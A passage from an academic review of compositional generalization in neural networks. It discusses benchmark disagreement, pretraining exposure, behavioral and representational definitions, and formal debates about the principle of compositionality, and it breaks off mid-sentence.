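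Each splitting strategy is based on a definition of compositional generalization. For example, length splits treat it as productivity, while template splits treat it as the ability to fill or form new patterns. If these definitions corresponded to real abilities, splits of the same kind should rank models similarly even when they use different data. But concurrence, the agreement between rankings, averaged 0.32 for splits with the same strategy and different data, and 0.38 for splits with different strategies and the same data. The source of the data was therefore a better predictor of how a test ranked models than the kind of generalization it was supposed to measure.

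The disagreement between tests is clearest for length splits. Sun and colleagues made a length split for COGS so that all four datasets had one. Concurrence between these splits ranged from −0.09 to 0.54 and averaged 0.16, below the average for all pairs of splits.

Even reversing a task can change a model's score. *Jump to better conclusions* introduced NACS, a version of SCAN in which the model receives the actions and produces the command. BART scored 67.6% on the "jump" split of NACS, compared with 0.4% on SCAN.

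### How much weight the result can bear

The comparison covers only six approaches, all of them now old. If two tests ranked six models at random, τ would typically differ from zero by about 0.35. The average over 153 pairs of tests varies less, but the pairs are far from independent because they all involve the same six approaches. The difference between 0.38 and 0.32 could easily disappear with other models.

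Training runs are also noisy. The transformer that scored 56.1% on COGS used the hyperparameters of Kim and Linzen, whose own transformer averaged 35%. Noise limits how high concurrence can go, but it can't explain most of the disagreement. If we treat 0.76 as the ceiling, the average concurrence of 0.22 is only 29% of it.

Kendall's τ compares models in pairs, which is also a problem when most models fail. On the "jump" split, five of the six approaches scored between 0% and 0.4%, so ten of the fifteen comparisons are between two models that both failed. Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation between the average accuracy on two splits and their concurrence (r = 0.026), which is reassuring. But an average can hide this problem, since the average on "jump" is 16% only because of T5.

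The finding that these tests often rank the same models differently seems solid. It is much less certain how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from the definitions.

### Bad tests or separate abilities?

Low agreement between tests could have two explanations, and both could be true. The scores may depend on things unrelated to compositional generalization, or the tests may accurately measure several different abilities that share a name.

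Direct evidence shows that some tests are flawed. T5 would have scored zero on COGS instead of 82.9% if Sun and colleagues had counted its unusual spacing as an error, and *ReCOGS* found that other details of the formulas had similar effects. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compared an easy COGS task with one that all current models fail. They argue that the training data for the hard task leave the correct answer ambiguous, or even contradict it. In tests where a model must match images with captions, *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) found biases in how designers made the wrong captions. The wrong captions can differ from the right ones in length, for instance, which gives models a shortcut.

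Researchers could test whether there are also separate abilities by measuring every concept with every method, a design from 1959 that *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes. Here, the concepts would be kinds of generalization, such as handling greater length or putting words in new roles, and the methods would be datasets. If the kinds are separate abilities, length tests on different datasets should agree with each other, and should agree less with other kinds of test on the same dataset. If the quirks of each dataset affect results more than the kind of generalization does, tests on the same dataset should agree most, and fixing the quirks should increase agreement across datasets.

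The disagreement between length splits fits the second pattern better. It doesn't rule out separate abilities, though, because the divisions between them may not match the splitting strategies. For example, Maeda and colleagues' work on COGS suggests that test sentences within a single benchmark require very different assumptions.

Such a study would also need to remove the effect of general ability. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) show one way to do this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They trained language models to judge how one sentence bears on another, and tested them on seven other datasets at several points during training. They then predicted each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score and correlated the prediction errors between datasets. A positive correlation means that a model that does better than predicted on one dataset tends to do so on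 the other. They found no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another.

### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have fully repeated Sun and colleagues' comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, but some newer studies bear on parts of it. Fu and Liu tested a Llama model and a Qwen model on two splits of GeoQuery. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen beat Llama on the template split (73.7% to 50.4%) but lost to it on the length split (28.2% to 43.2%). This is a large reversal within a single dataset, but a comparison of only two models can't establish a general pattern.

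The largest recent comparison covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks of abilities and safety, but doesn't focus on compositional generalization. In it, Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than being meant to measure the same concept (with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138, respectively). Benchmarks of reasoning often agreed as much with benchmarks of knowledge as with one another. General ability may explain some of that, since the analysis doesn't remove its effect. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024, so the influence of test design isn't limited to older models.

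Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks*, tested six models with seven kinds of prompt on finding time expressions and events in text. Rankings on deliberately altered sentences resembled those on longer texts and new subjects, but not those on the "compositional" test. In that test, the model has to find time expressions and events together instead of separately, and no combinations are held out, so the test uses another definition of compositional generalization.

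Agreement between tests may depend partly on model size. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compared snapshots of models taken during training and found that performance on one dataset was usually a poor predictor of performance on another. The correlation was higher in larger models.

### When nobody knows what the model has seen

A more basic difficulty is that a pretrained model may have already seen the combinations a test is meant to withhold. COGS keeps "hedgehog" out of object position in its training data, but the web text used to pretrain T5 almost certainly contains sentences in which someone sees or likes a hedgehog. Even a controlled dataset can contain overlap that is hard to notice, such as the equivalent sequences that Pruthi and colleagues studied, but researchers can at least search for it. They can't search the training data of many language models, because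 the data are not public.

In 2022, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky tested how much this exposure matters. They replaced the held-out words of COGS in two ways and trained T5 on the altered data. In one version, they replaced "hedgehog" with a string such as "bahufowu", after checking that the string did not appear in the pretraining text. In the other, they replaced it with a new symbol that had no pretrained vector. Overall accuracy on the 21 groups fell from about 83% to 64–69% with strings and to 6–32% with new symbols.

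They also tested the replaced words in new sentences where the words kept their familiar roles. The table compares accuracy on these sentences with accuracy on the lexical groups, where the words have new roles.

| Held-out words | Familiar roles | New roles |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary English words | 97% | 96% |
| random strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| new symbols | 38–79% | 7–37% |

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated compositional generalization in pretrained models. The results with new symbols support this most clearly, because accuracy fell much further in new roles than in familiar ones. With strings, T5 did no better in familiar roles than in new ones, so most of the loss may come from difficulty with strange words rather than with recombining them.

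Even the results with new symbols are hard to interpret. A small T5 without pretraining scored 75% on this version, while the fully pretrained one scored 28%. If the new symbols only removed an unfair advantage, the pretrained network should have done about as well as the one without pretraining. It did much worse, so pretraining seems to have made it less able to use unfamiliar vectors. The experiment shows that the original scores depend on the choice of words, but it doesn't show how much of the 83% came from having seen the test combinations.

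Sun and colleagues repeated the string replacement on more datasets, and it changed the ranking of models. On the "turn left" split of SCAN, T5 fell from first place with 70.3% to fifth with 20.0% in one version, while the one-way LSTM rose from 61.1% to 69.4%. But replacing words did little to make the tests agree. Average concurrence among the altered splits fell from 0.49 to 0.41 with SCAN included, and rose from 0.63 to 0.66 without it. Uncontrolled exposure is therefore a fault in these tests, but it doesn't explain most of their disagreement.

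Peng, Uselis and colleagues found similar problems with images in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, a study of how well versions of CLIP match properties to objects. On synthetic data with known training pairings, accuracy fell steadily as more of the test pairings were new. For real benchmarks, they had to estimate which pairings were new from the overlap with COCO, a public collection of captioned images.

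However, Jabbar and colleagues argue that pretraining can resolve the ambiguities in the hard COGS task without invalidating it as a test of compositional generalization. This seems reasonable if the model learns how English works in general from other text, but not if it has already seen the test combinations.

### Estimating compositionality without a split

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, propose a test of compositionality that doesn't use unseen combinations. They show a language model every example in a small dataset and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. The program can be compact if the model has inferred how the parts combine, but otherwise it may have to list the examples. The idea of measuring compositionality by compression comes from *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*.

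In their task, the input is a string of four letters, and the output is a four-by-four grid of dots and stars. Each position in the string has two possible letters, so there are 16 inputs, and each position controls four cells of the grid. Xu and colleagues convert the model's program into a table and measure its size:

- The ideal table has eight entries, one for each possible letter. Each entry links one letter to four cells, so its size is 5, and the total is 40.
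- A table that lists all 16 examples links four letters to 16 cells each time, for a total of 16 × 20 = 320.
- Each wrong output adds 20, the cost of listing that example separately.

If L is the total, the score is

C = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. For example, a program with a table of size 60 and one wrong output has L = 80 and scores about 86. A program that correctly lists all the examples scores 0.

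Xu and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows average scores for four of them.

| Cells controlled by each position | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one row | 95.7 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 0.0 |
| a two-by-two block | 57.1 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 0.0 |
| one column | 27.3 | 30.4 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| four random cells | 0.7 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

Models scored low for different reasons. GPT-4o wrote compact programs that were almost always wrong, while Gemini 2.5's programs were usually right but often used tables not much smaller than a full list. The ideal table has a size of 40 in every setting, so the data are equally compositional. Xu and colleagues suggest that rows are easiest because a row is an unbroken piece of text, while the cells of a column are scattered. The score therefore depends heavily on how easy the pattern is to spot.

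Programming skill doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because when Xu and colleagues described the rules in words, the four models they checked turned them into correct programs at least 98% of the time. A more serious limitation is that converting programs to tables relies on hand-made rules, which may not work for other tasks.

They also gave four models an ordinary held-out test, with eight examples to learn from and the other inputs unseen. Accuracy on this test did not correlate significantly with C, so these two measures also disagree. In the block setting, for instance, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 86.7% of unseen inputs but had a C of only 1.9.

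This is probably because applying a rule and writing it down are different abilities. People can understand new sentences without being able to write a grammar of their language. Once a model has seen all 16 examples, no unseen combinations remain, so C measures how well it can find and state a rule, not whether it generalizes compositionally.

This task also doesn't need the new method to avoid exposure in pretraining. Xu and colleagues generated the connections between letters and cells at random, so a model could hardly have learned the held-out answers beforehand. Inventing new tasks seems better than giving up the split, but it only works for artificial tasks, because a test on an invented version of English wouldn't measure what a model knows about English.

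## Is it a matter of behavior or of inner structure?

The tests described so far score a network's outputs. Some researchers think this is enough, because they see compositional generalization as a behavior. Others think correct outputs count only if the network produces them by representing the concepts separately and combining them.

### Right on the parts, right on the whole

McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, define "compositional behavior" without referring to anything inside the network. If a model gives correct outputs for what people would regard as the parts of an input, alone or in other combinations, it should also give a correct output for the whole. For example, a system that can give a route from X to Y and another from Y to Z should also give one from X to Z.

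People decide what the parts are, so the model may divide the input differently internally. The definition also ignores what the model saw in training. McCurdy and colleagues treat success on unseen combinations as a special case, partly because "generalization" is itself hard to define.

These choices have some odd consequences. A model that memorized all nine cells of the color-and-shape grid meets the definition. So does a model that gets every part wrong, because the definition only covers cases where the parts are right. A single mistake on a whole with familiar parts violates it, so probably no person would qualify. The definition works better as a measure of the share of wholes a model gets right, among those whose parts it gets right.

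### What researchers thought of the definition

McCurdy and colleagues sent a survey to 603 researchers, most of whom had published on compositionality in machine learning, and 79 completed it. Of these, 81% accepted the definition as a working one. Only 53% thought current behavioral tests were enough to show that a model meets it, but 74% thought it unnecessary to find interpretable parts in the model's representations.

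Many respondents who saw no need for interpretable parts pointed out that the definition concerns behavior, so behavioral evidence must be enough in principle, and that we judge people the same way. The respondents therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about the quality of the existing tests. Even many who accepted the tests worried that synthetic tasks might not reflect performance in realistic settings.

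Many respondents also criticized the definition itself as too vague to be useful in research. People may disagree about the parts, and respondent Andrew Lampinen cited evidence that education affects how people interpret compound words. Others noted that the meaning of a whole can depend on more than its parts, so dividing a sentence correctly isn't enough to determine what it means. McCurdy and colleagues intended human judgment to cover the output's correctness too, but they acknowledge that the definition's wording leaves this out.

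The most serious objection for our purposes is that a model could meet the definition by memorizing a dataset. Several respondents argued that such a model would be uninteresting, since nobody would expect it to do as well on other data. Requiring that the composed whole be absent from the training data would fix this, but then we need to know what that data contained.

The survey answers date from late 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and cover only transformers and only natural and formal languages. In mid-2023, McCurdy and colleagues invited respondents to update their answers. Of the fifteen who replied, ten had not changed their views. The finding that 88% thought the models of the time fell short is weak evidence about current models, but the objections to the definition don't depend on any particular model.

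### Learning to combine through practice

The best-known behavioral argument in favor of neural networks comes from *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). Its method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on a series of small invented languages. Each language comes with a few translated examples, called the support set, and new expressions to translate, called queries.

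In the standard version of the task, each language has four words for colors and three function words, and the support set has 14 examples. "Dax" might mean red, "wif" might mean blue, and "kiki" might swap the words on either side of it, so "dax kiki wif" would mean blue red. The same words have other meanings in the next language, so storing the meanings in the network's weights would not help. The network has to work them out from the support set, which it receives with each query. Training stops after 100,000 languages, and the network then has to translate queries in new languages with its weights fixed.

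Lake and Baroni present the results as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Of the seven models they considered, they found that only the network trained in this way was both as systematic and as flexible as people. Human-like behavior here includes mistakes. In one version of the training, a fifth of the queries had answers that imitated typical human errors, such as translating word by word. Others have since extended the idea. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained on many related tasks did well on combinations of colors and animals that were missing from its study examples.

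Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what would guarantee systematicity, and Lake and Baroni propose practice as the answer. They expect their method to work only when a new language resembles the practice languages, and they do not address productivity.

### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, examined how much this success proves. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

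1. Benchmark evidence is accuracy on a standard test set.
2. Behavioral evidence comes from changing the structure of the task in controlled ways and checking whether the network still applies the rules.
3. Grammar-level evidence would require extracting an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and showing that it predicts the network's answers.

They tested the first two levels. In their view, behavior can show that a network fails to apply rules systematically, but only the third level could establish that it succeeds.

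On the benchmark, a copy of Lake and Baroni's transformer translated 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly. But the test languages differed from the training languages mainly in which word had which meaning. Of the 200 test languages, 178 used a set of three rule forms that had occurred together in training, and only one contained a form absent from training. Accuracy also fell from 98.4% for two-word inputs to 64.5% for eight-word inputs, although training had included every length in that range.

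Willkomm and colleagues then changed the rules. The network was 95% accurate on new pairings of familiar input and output patterns. In all the training languages, a function word followed its first argument. When it came first, accuracy was 45% for functions with one argument and 13% for functions with two. Every color word in training had also stood for a single color. When a word stood for two colors, the network translated it on its own as one, even when it reproduced every example in the support set. Lake and Baroni's own condition predicts failures like these, because training never included such rules.

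Another test stayed entirely within the training range. It used a function f that swaps its two arguments and a function g that leaves them in order. Let a, b, c and d be words for the colors A, B, C and D, and consider the query

a f b g c f d.

The answer depends on how the words are grouped, and the support set contains enough examples to settle this. In the version of the language used here, the correct grouping is (a f (b g c)) f d:

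- "b g c" keeps the order and gives B C.
- "a f (b g c)" swaps A with B C and gives B C A.
- The last f swaps B C A with D and gives D B C A.

The network got the inner part, "a f b g c", right every time. It also got the outer part right 98.8% of the time when the inner part was replaced by its correct result, as in "b c a f d". But it got none of the 5,000 full queries right. In 80.5% of them, it answered D C B A, reversing all the colors as if g were another f. No grouping of the words allows this answer, because g, the function between b and c, always leaves B before C.

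By McCurdy and colleagues' definition, this is a clear failure, because the network got the parts right but not the whole. Neither length nor the number of functions explains it, since the network answered every query of the form "a f b f c f d" correctly. Willkomm and colleagues link the result to the "coverage principle", the idea that transformers generalize mainly by swapping fragments they have seen in the same contexts.

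All three networks that Lake and Baroni released answer at most 4.6% of these full queries correctly, but the one trained without imitated human errors makes different mistakes. In 54% of cases it answers B A D C, which would be correct if g took precedence, and another 36% of its answers fit some other grouping. This network may have learned what f and g do and get only the grouping wrong.

Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how people would do in these conditions, which matters because Lake and Baroni's claim was about being human-like. It seems quite possible that people would also struggle to infer the order of precedence from 14 examples. The experiment shows that practice of this kind doesn't guarantee systematicity, but not that the network fails where people succeed.

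### The case for looking inside

Pavlick calls held-out tests "neither necessary nor sufficient" in the slides *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, using the example of a blue circle. A network might succeed because its vector for the blue circle lies between those for a red circle and a blue square, without that vector being composed of "blue" and "circle". A system that does combine concepts might still fail because it misperceives the color, or because it has seen so many red circles that it expects any circle to be red.

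Pavlick instead proposes four requirements for a network's concepts. They must respond to the right features of the world, keep roughly the same representation across inputs, be separable from one another, and affect the network's output. The experiments used simple figures that varied in shape, layout and stroke. To test separability, the researchers removed layout information from a network's vectors, then checked whether a classifier could still identify the shape and stroke. The networks met the first three requirements, but the evidence for the fourth was inconclusive, so it remains unclear whether the networks used the structure the researchers had found.

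### Words and their positions

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence on that point. The paper starts from the problem that adding up the vectors of the words in a sentence gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total. A representation therefore has to link each word, called a filler, to its position, called a role.

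One way to do this is to multiply each filler's vector by its role's vector and add up the results:

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for a filler and its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, each letter is a single number, with A = 1 and C = 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are [1, 0] and [0, 1]. Ignoring W and b, the list CA becomes 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1], and AC becomes [1, 3].

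McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the vectors of trained networks, replaced those vectors with the ones the formula produced, and checked whether the networks still gave correct answers. They began with four types of small network that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When each letter's role was defined by its distance from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97% for every network type and task. They then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, a language model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and language. When the roles were suited to each task, the replacement lowered average accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points.

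They also edited parts of the vectors. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edits, an average of 90.3% had the intended effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the structure, because it shows that changing the vector changes the output, which merely finding information in the vector would not show.

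In a further test, they left out some pairs of fillers and roles when fitting the formula. For example, they might fit it only to lists without C in third place. The formula still predicted the vectors for most of the missing pairs much better than chance, so the networks seem to have a general way of linking words to positions. But these pairs had appeared in the networks' own training data, so the test shows how the networks represent familiar combinations but doesn't show whether they can handle unseen ones.

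If networks have such structure, it is puzzling that so many have failed tests like COGS, where a familiar word appears in a new role. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for the combinations it has encountered. Their example is word2vec, an early method that learns one vector for each word. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is supposed to come close to the vector for "queen". Even if this holds exactly, word2vec is only a lookup table. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place.

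This explanation is plausible but untested. The evidence of poor generalization comes from earlier studies, not from the networks that McCoy and colleagues analyzed. To test it directly, researchers could train a network on a dataset such as COGS, look for this structure in its vectors for combinations in the training data, and then check whether the same formula fits its vectors for combinations that are not.

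### Does generalization require a particular geometry?

The earlier proof by Uselis and colleagues showed that additive color and shape vectors are enough for generalization. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that such vectors are also necessary. They consider a fixed vision model that turns each picture into a vector. A separate linear classifier for each concept then draws a flat boundary between its values, such as red and blue. They impose three conditions:

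- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, there is some vector that the classifiers would label with that combination.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations label all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to each picture.

For concepts with two values each, they prove that the vectors must then be additive, and that the directions in which different concepts change them must be orthogonal, or at right angles. With color and shape, this means

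v(blue circle) = u(blue) + u(circle), and

(u(blue) − u(red)) ⊥ (u(square) − u(circle)).

A small example shows why adding is not enough. Suppose the four vectors are as follows:

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| red | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| blue | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |

These vectors are additive, because changing red to blue always adds (2, 0) and changing a circle to a square always adds (1, 2). But the two changes are not at right angles. If we train the color classifier on every combination except the red square, using the usual training method, its boundary approaches the line that leaves the widest gap between the red and blue examples. This is the vertical line where the first number is 1. The red square lies exactly on this line, so the classifier can't assign it a color. If we leave out the blue square instead, the boundary slants and the classifier labels the blue square correctly.

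If changing a circle to a square added (0, 2), the four vectors would form a rectangle. Any three would then give the same boundary, and the fourth would be on the correct side. The general proof uses the same idea. Stability forces every training example to lie at the edge of the gap, so changing the shape can't affect the score for color. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that additive and orthogonal vectors are sufficient in this setting.

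The "requires" in the title depends heavily on the theorem's conditions. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealization, and it is a much stricter requirement than success on one held-out combination. If the blue square in the rectangle moves from (2, 2) to (3, 3), the vectors are no longer additive. But classifiers trained on the other three combinations would still put their boundaries where the first and second numbers equal 1, and would correctly label the new point blue and square. A network can therefore pass an ordinary held-out test without having the geometry in the theorem.

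Real vision models only partly have this geometry. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, an additive formula generally scored 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, while a random baseline scored 0.12 to 0.42. The directions for different concepts were close to orthogonal, with an average similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models with a better additive fit also tended to be more accurate on unseen combinations.

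This correlation supports the theory, but it doesn't show that the geometry causes the higher accuracy. The test combinations were new to the classifiers, which trained on a tenth of all combinations, but the vision models had already learned from huge collections of images that may have included many of the same pairings.

### When a model's vectors and answers disagree

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared evidence from behavior and from inner structure in the same language models. Their questions test what an adjective-noun phrase implies. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Setting a new record means setting a record, but arresting an alleged thief may not mean arresting a thief.

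Dhar and colleagues tested twelve models from four families, first by scoring their answers. The scores varied widely between versions of the same model. On the task with examples like the alleged thief, Llama-2 7B scored 78 before it was tuned to follow instructions and 18 afterwards. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the models' internal vectors. The classifiers consistently did better than chance, and their results were similar across versions. The researchers conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but often fail to express it in their answers.

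Both the behavioral and the internal evidence in this comparison have weaknesses. On the task about cars and elephants, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33. A model that always gives the same answer gets this score if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect how a model responds to the prompt more than what it has learned about adjectives. The classifiers behind the internal evidence are trained on the correct answers, so they can pick up information that the model never uses. Dhar and colleagues ran no experiments like McCoy and colleagues' edits to check whether the model uses it.

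### What inner structure can tell us

Compositional representations do not seem to be necessary for compositional generalization in the ordinary sense of success on unseen combinations. The theorem that they are necessary applies only to networks that meet much stricter conditions. They are also not sufficient if they cover only the combinations seen in training, or if the rest of the network doesn't use them. If we required the structure to extend to unseen combinations and control the output correctly, any network that met the requirement would generalize, but we would still have to test unseen combinations to check whether a network met it.

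It therefore seems best to define compositional generalization by behavior and use inner structure to explain it. With a good explanation, we could tell Evans's two speakers apart, one with a rule and one with a memorized list, without testing them on a new name. When nobody knows what a language model was trained on, evidence about how it produces an answer may be the best way to distinguish recombination from recall. A good explanation can also give us reason to expect success on combinations that nobody has tested.

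Inner structure matters more than behavior to Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of whether a network is guaranteed to generalize compositionally. No finite set of correct answers can provide that guarantee, so Willkomm and colleagues are right to ask for a grammar recovered from the network itself. But people can generalize compositionally without such a guarantee, and we credit them with the ability even though nobody has recovered a grammar from a brain. A definition that required a recovered grammar would hold networks to a standard we don't apply to people.

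## What do general definitions of compositionality require?

The behavioral definition by McCurdy and colleagues relies on people to decide what the parts of an input are. A general definition would have to specify the parts for any language, function or network. Montague's principle is a candidate because it requires only that the parts and their arrangement determine the whole, but it excludes almost nothing unless we add something to it.

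### Making any language compositional

Zadrozny proved this point in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994). Take any language and any assignment m of meanings to its expressions. There is always another assignment, μ, such that

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s),

where s.t is the expression s followed by the expression t. Every new meaning is a function. To find the meaning of a whole, we apply the function for its first part to the meaning of its second part, so μ is compositional. We can also get the old meaning of any expression back by applying its new meaning to the expression itself.

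Zadrozny's example is a language with the words "high", "wall" and "seas" and the phrases "high wall" and "high seas". A high wall is a wall that is high, but the high seas are the open sea, so the second phrase is an idiom. The construction treats each function as a list of inputs and outputs:

| New meaning | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| μ(wall) | "wall" | the old meaning of "wall" |
| μ(seas) | "seas" | the old meaning of "seas" |
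| μ(high) | "high" | the old meaning of "high" |
| | μ(wall) | μ(high wall) |
| | μ(seas) | μ(high seas) |
| μ(high wall) | "high wall" | a wall that is high |
| μ(high seas) | "high seas" | the open sea |

To interpret "high seas", we look up μ(seas) in the list for "high" and find μ(high seas), which is itself a list. We then look up the phrase "high seas" in this second list and find "the open sea". The idiom now satisfies the principle, but only because the new meaning of "high" includes an entry for every phrase that starts with it. If we add "building" to the language, "high" needs another entry. Someone who knew only the entries for walls and seas could not work out what a high building is.

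Zadrozny shows that requiring the new meanings to be computable doesn't help, because a computer can calculate them whenever it can list the expressions and calculate the old meanings. We could even make the meaning of a sentence a function of the meanings of its letters instead of its words.

### The replies of 1998

Kazmi and Pelletier objected that Zadrozny's μ replaces the original meanings with functions, so it doesn't show that the original meanings were compositional. They also pointed out that it would be much simpler to let every expression mean itself. This is compositional too, and we can still recover the original meanings, but it doesn't explain what the expressions mean. Pelletier's summary adds that Zadrozny's construction uses the words themselves, not just their meanings.

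Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, starts from what a real failure of compositionality looks like. We need two expressions with the same meaning that produce different meanings when we put them in the same place. One of his examples compares these texts:

- A man is walking in the park. He whistles.
- It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park. He whistles.

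The first sentences of the two texts are true in exactly the same situations. If that is all there is to meaning, they are synonyms, but only one of them gives "he" someone to refer to. Semanticists responded by developing a richer theory of meaning, in which a sentence also affects how we interpret the next one. Zadrozny's construction would give the two sentences different lists, which would remove the problem without explaining how they differ.

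Westerståhl adds that the theorem is more complicated than it needs to be. We could pair each expression a with its meaning, so that its new meaning is ⟨a, m(a)⟩. No two expressions then have the same meaning, so no counterexample is possible.

Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, reply that any compositional assignment must give different meanings to expressions that are not interchangeable. They also prove that a version of the construction gives the same meaning to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. They argue that insisting the original synonyms stay synonyms adds a requirement to the principle of compositionality.

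This reply seems correct and compatible with Westerståhl's main point. The principle rules things out once we have fixed the grammar and the meanings, as semanticists usually do. For neural networks, nobody has fixed the meanings in advance. A network usually gives different inputs at least slightly different vectors, and an assignment that never gives two expressions the same meaning is automatically compositional. Under Montague's formula alone, almost any network would therefore have compositional representations, even before training.

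### Restricting the parts and the rule

Zadrozny proposes limiting which functions can serve as combination rules, and uses ordinary numerals as an example. One grammar builds a numeral by appending a digit to an existing numeral. If the existing numeral has value N and the digit has value D, the new numeral has value 10N + D. Appending 4 to 27, for instance, gives 10 × 27 + 4 = 274.

Suppose we allow only rules of the form aN + bD + c. Three examples then determine the rule. The numeral 00 has the value 0, so c = 0. The numeral 01 has the value 1, so b = 1, and 10 has the value 10, so a = 10. A learner limited to such rules could work out the value of any numeral, however long. If we allow polynomials of any degree, every finite set of examples has a polynomial that fits it, even when some of the values given are wrong, and the examples no longer determine the values of other numerals.

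Another grammar builds the same numerals by adding a digit at the front. Putting 2 in front of 7 adds 20, but putting it in front of 74 adds 200. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial can compute the new numeral's value from the values of the added digit and the original numeral. Because this grammar allows numerals to start with zero, no function of those two values can. The numerals 07 and 7 have the same value, but putting 2 in front of them gives 207 and 27.

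The two grammars produce the same numerals with the same values, but only one is compositional. A useful definition therefore has to restrict the parts as well as the rule, or give a principled way to choose them. Zadrozny leaves open which rules to allow in general, since polynomials would make little sense for nouns and verbs.

### Five tests instead of one definition

*Compositionality decomposed* responds to the problem by separating five ideas that people associate with compositionality and turning each into a test of behavior. It does not propose a new definition. The table illustrates the ideas with commands like those in SCAN.

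| Test | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| systematicity | whether a network recombines known parts and rules | It knows "jump" and "walk twice", and has to carry out "jump twice". |
| productivity | whether it can handle longer inputs than in training | It has trained on commands with up to two actions, and gets one with five. |
| substitutivity | whether its answers stay the same when a synonym replaces a word | If "hop" means "jump", "hop twice" should produce the same actions as "jump twice". |
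| localism | whether it combines parts locally or globally | "Walk left" should contribute the same actions to a long command as it produces alone. |
| overgeneralization | whether it favors rules or exceptions during training | Its training data wrongly pair "jump twice" with three jumps, but it still jumps twice. |

The substitutivity test is close to Westerståhl's test for failures of compositionality, but it applies to a network's answers rather than a theory of meaning. The overgeneralization test is unusual because it counts a wrong answer as evidence of compositionality. If a network outputs two jumps when its training data gives a different answer, it must have learned a rule from other commands.

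Localism relates to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction between local and global versions of the principle of compositionality. In the local version, the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts and how they combine. "Book thieves steal" must then mean the same as "biblioklepts steal", because "book thieves" and "biblioklepts" are synonyms. In the global version, the two sentences could differ in meaning, because "book thieves" has parts of its own and "biblioklepts" does not. The network that Willkomm and colleagues studied seems to fail a test of localism, because it got both parts of a nested query right but never the whole.

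In 2020, *Compositionality decomposed* applied the tests to a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer, and found strengths and weaknesses in each. It also reviews earlier experiments in which networks had to apply several lookup tables in sequence. Each table was fully specified in training, so the only difficulty was combining them. Of many networks with different random starting weights, only a very small fraction behaved compositionally. Later work consistently obtained complete solutions by giving the networks extra guidance about which parts of the input to attend to.

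Five scores are more informative than one, but there is no rule for weighing them to decide which networks to call compositional. A network might pass the test of systematicity and fail the test of localism. A perfect score also isn't always desirable. "Likely" and "probable" mean nearly the same thing, but "Jacques is probable to leave" is bad English, so a language model shouldn't treat the words as interchangeable everywhere. Whoever builds the tests must also know the parts, the synonyms and the exceptions beforehand. The tests are general in that we can build a version for many tasks, but each version needs its own grammar.

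### Functions that work in steps

Ram, Klinger and Gray (2024), in *What makes Models Compositional?*, define compositional functions mathematically. A function f takes a sequence of tokens X = x₁, …, x_L and has four components:

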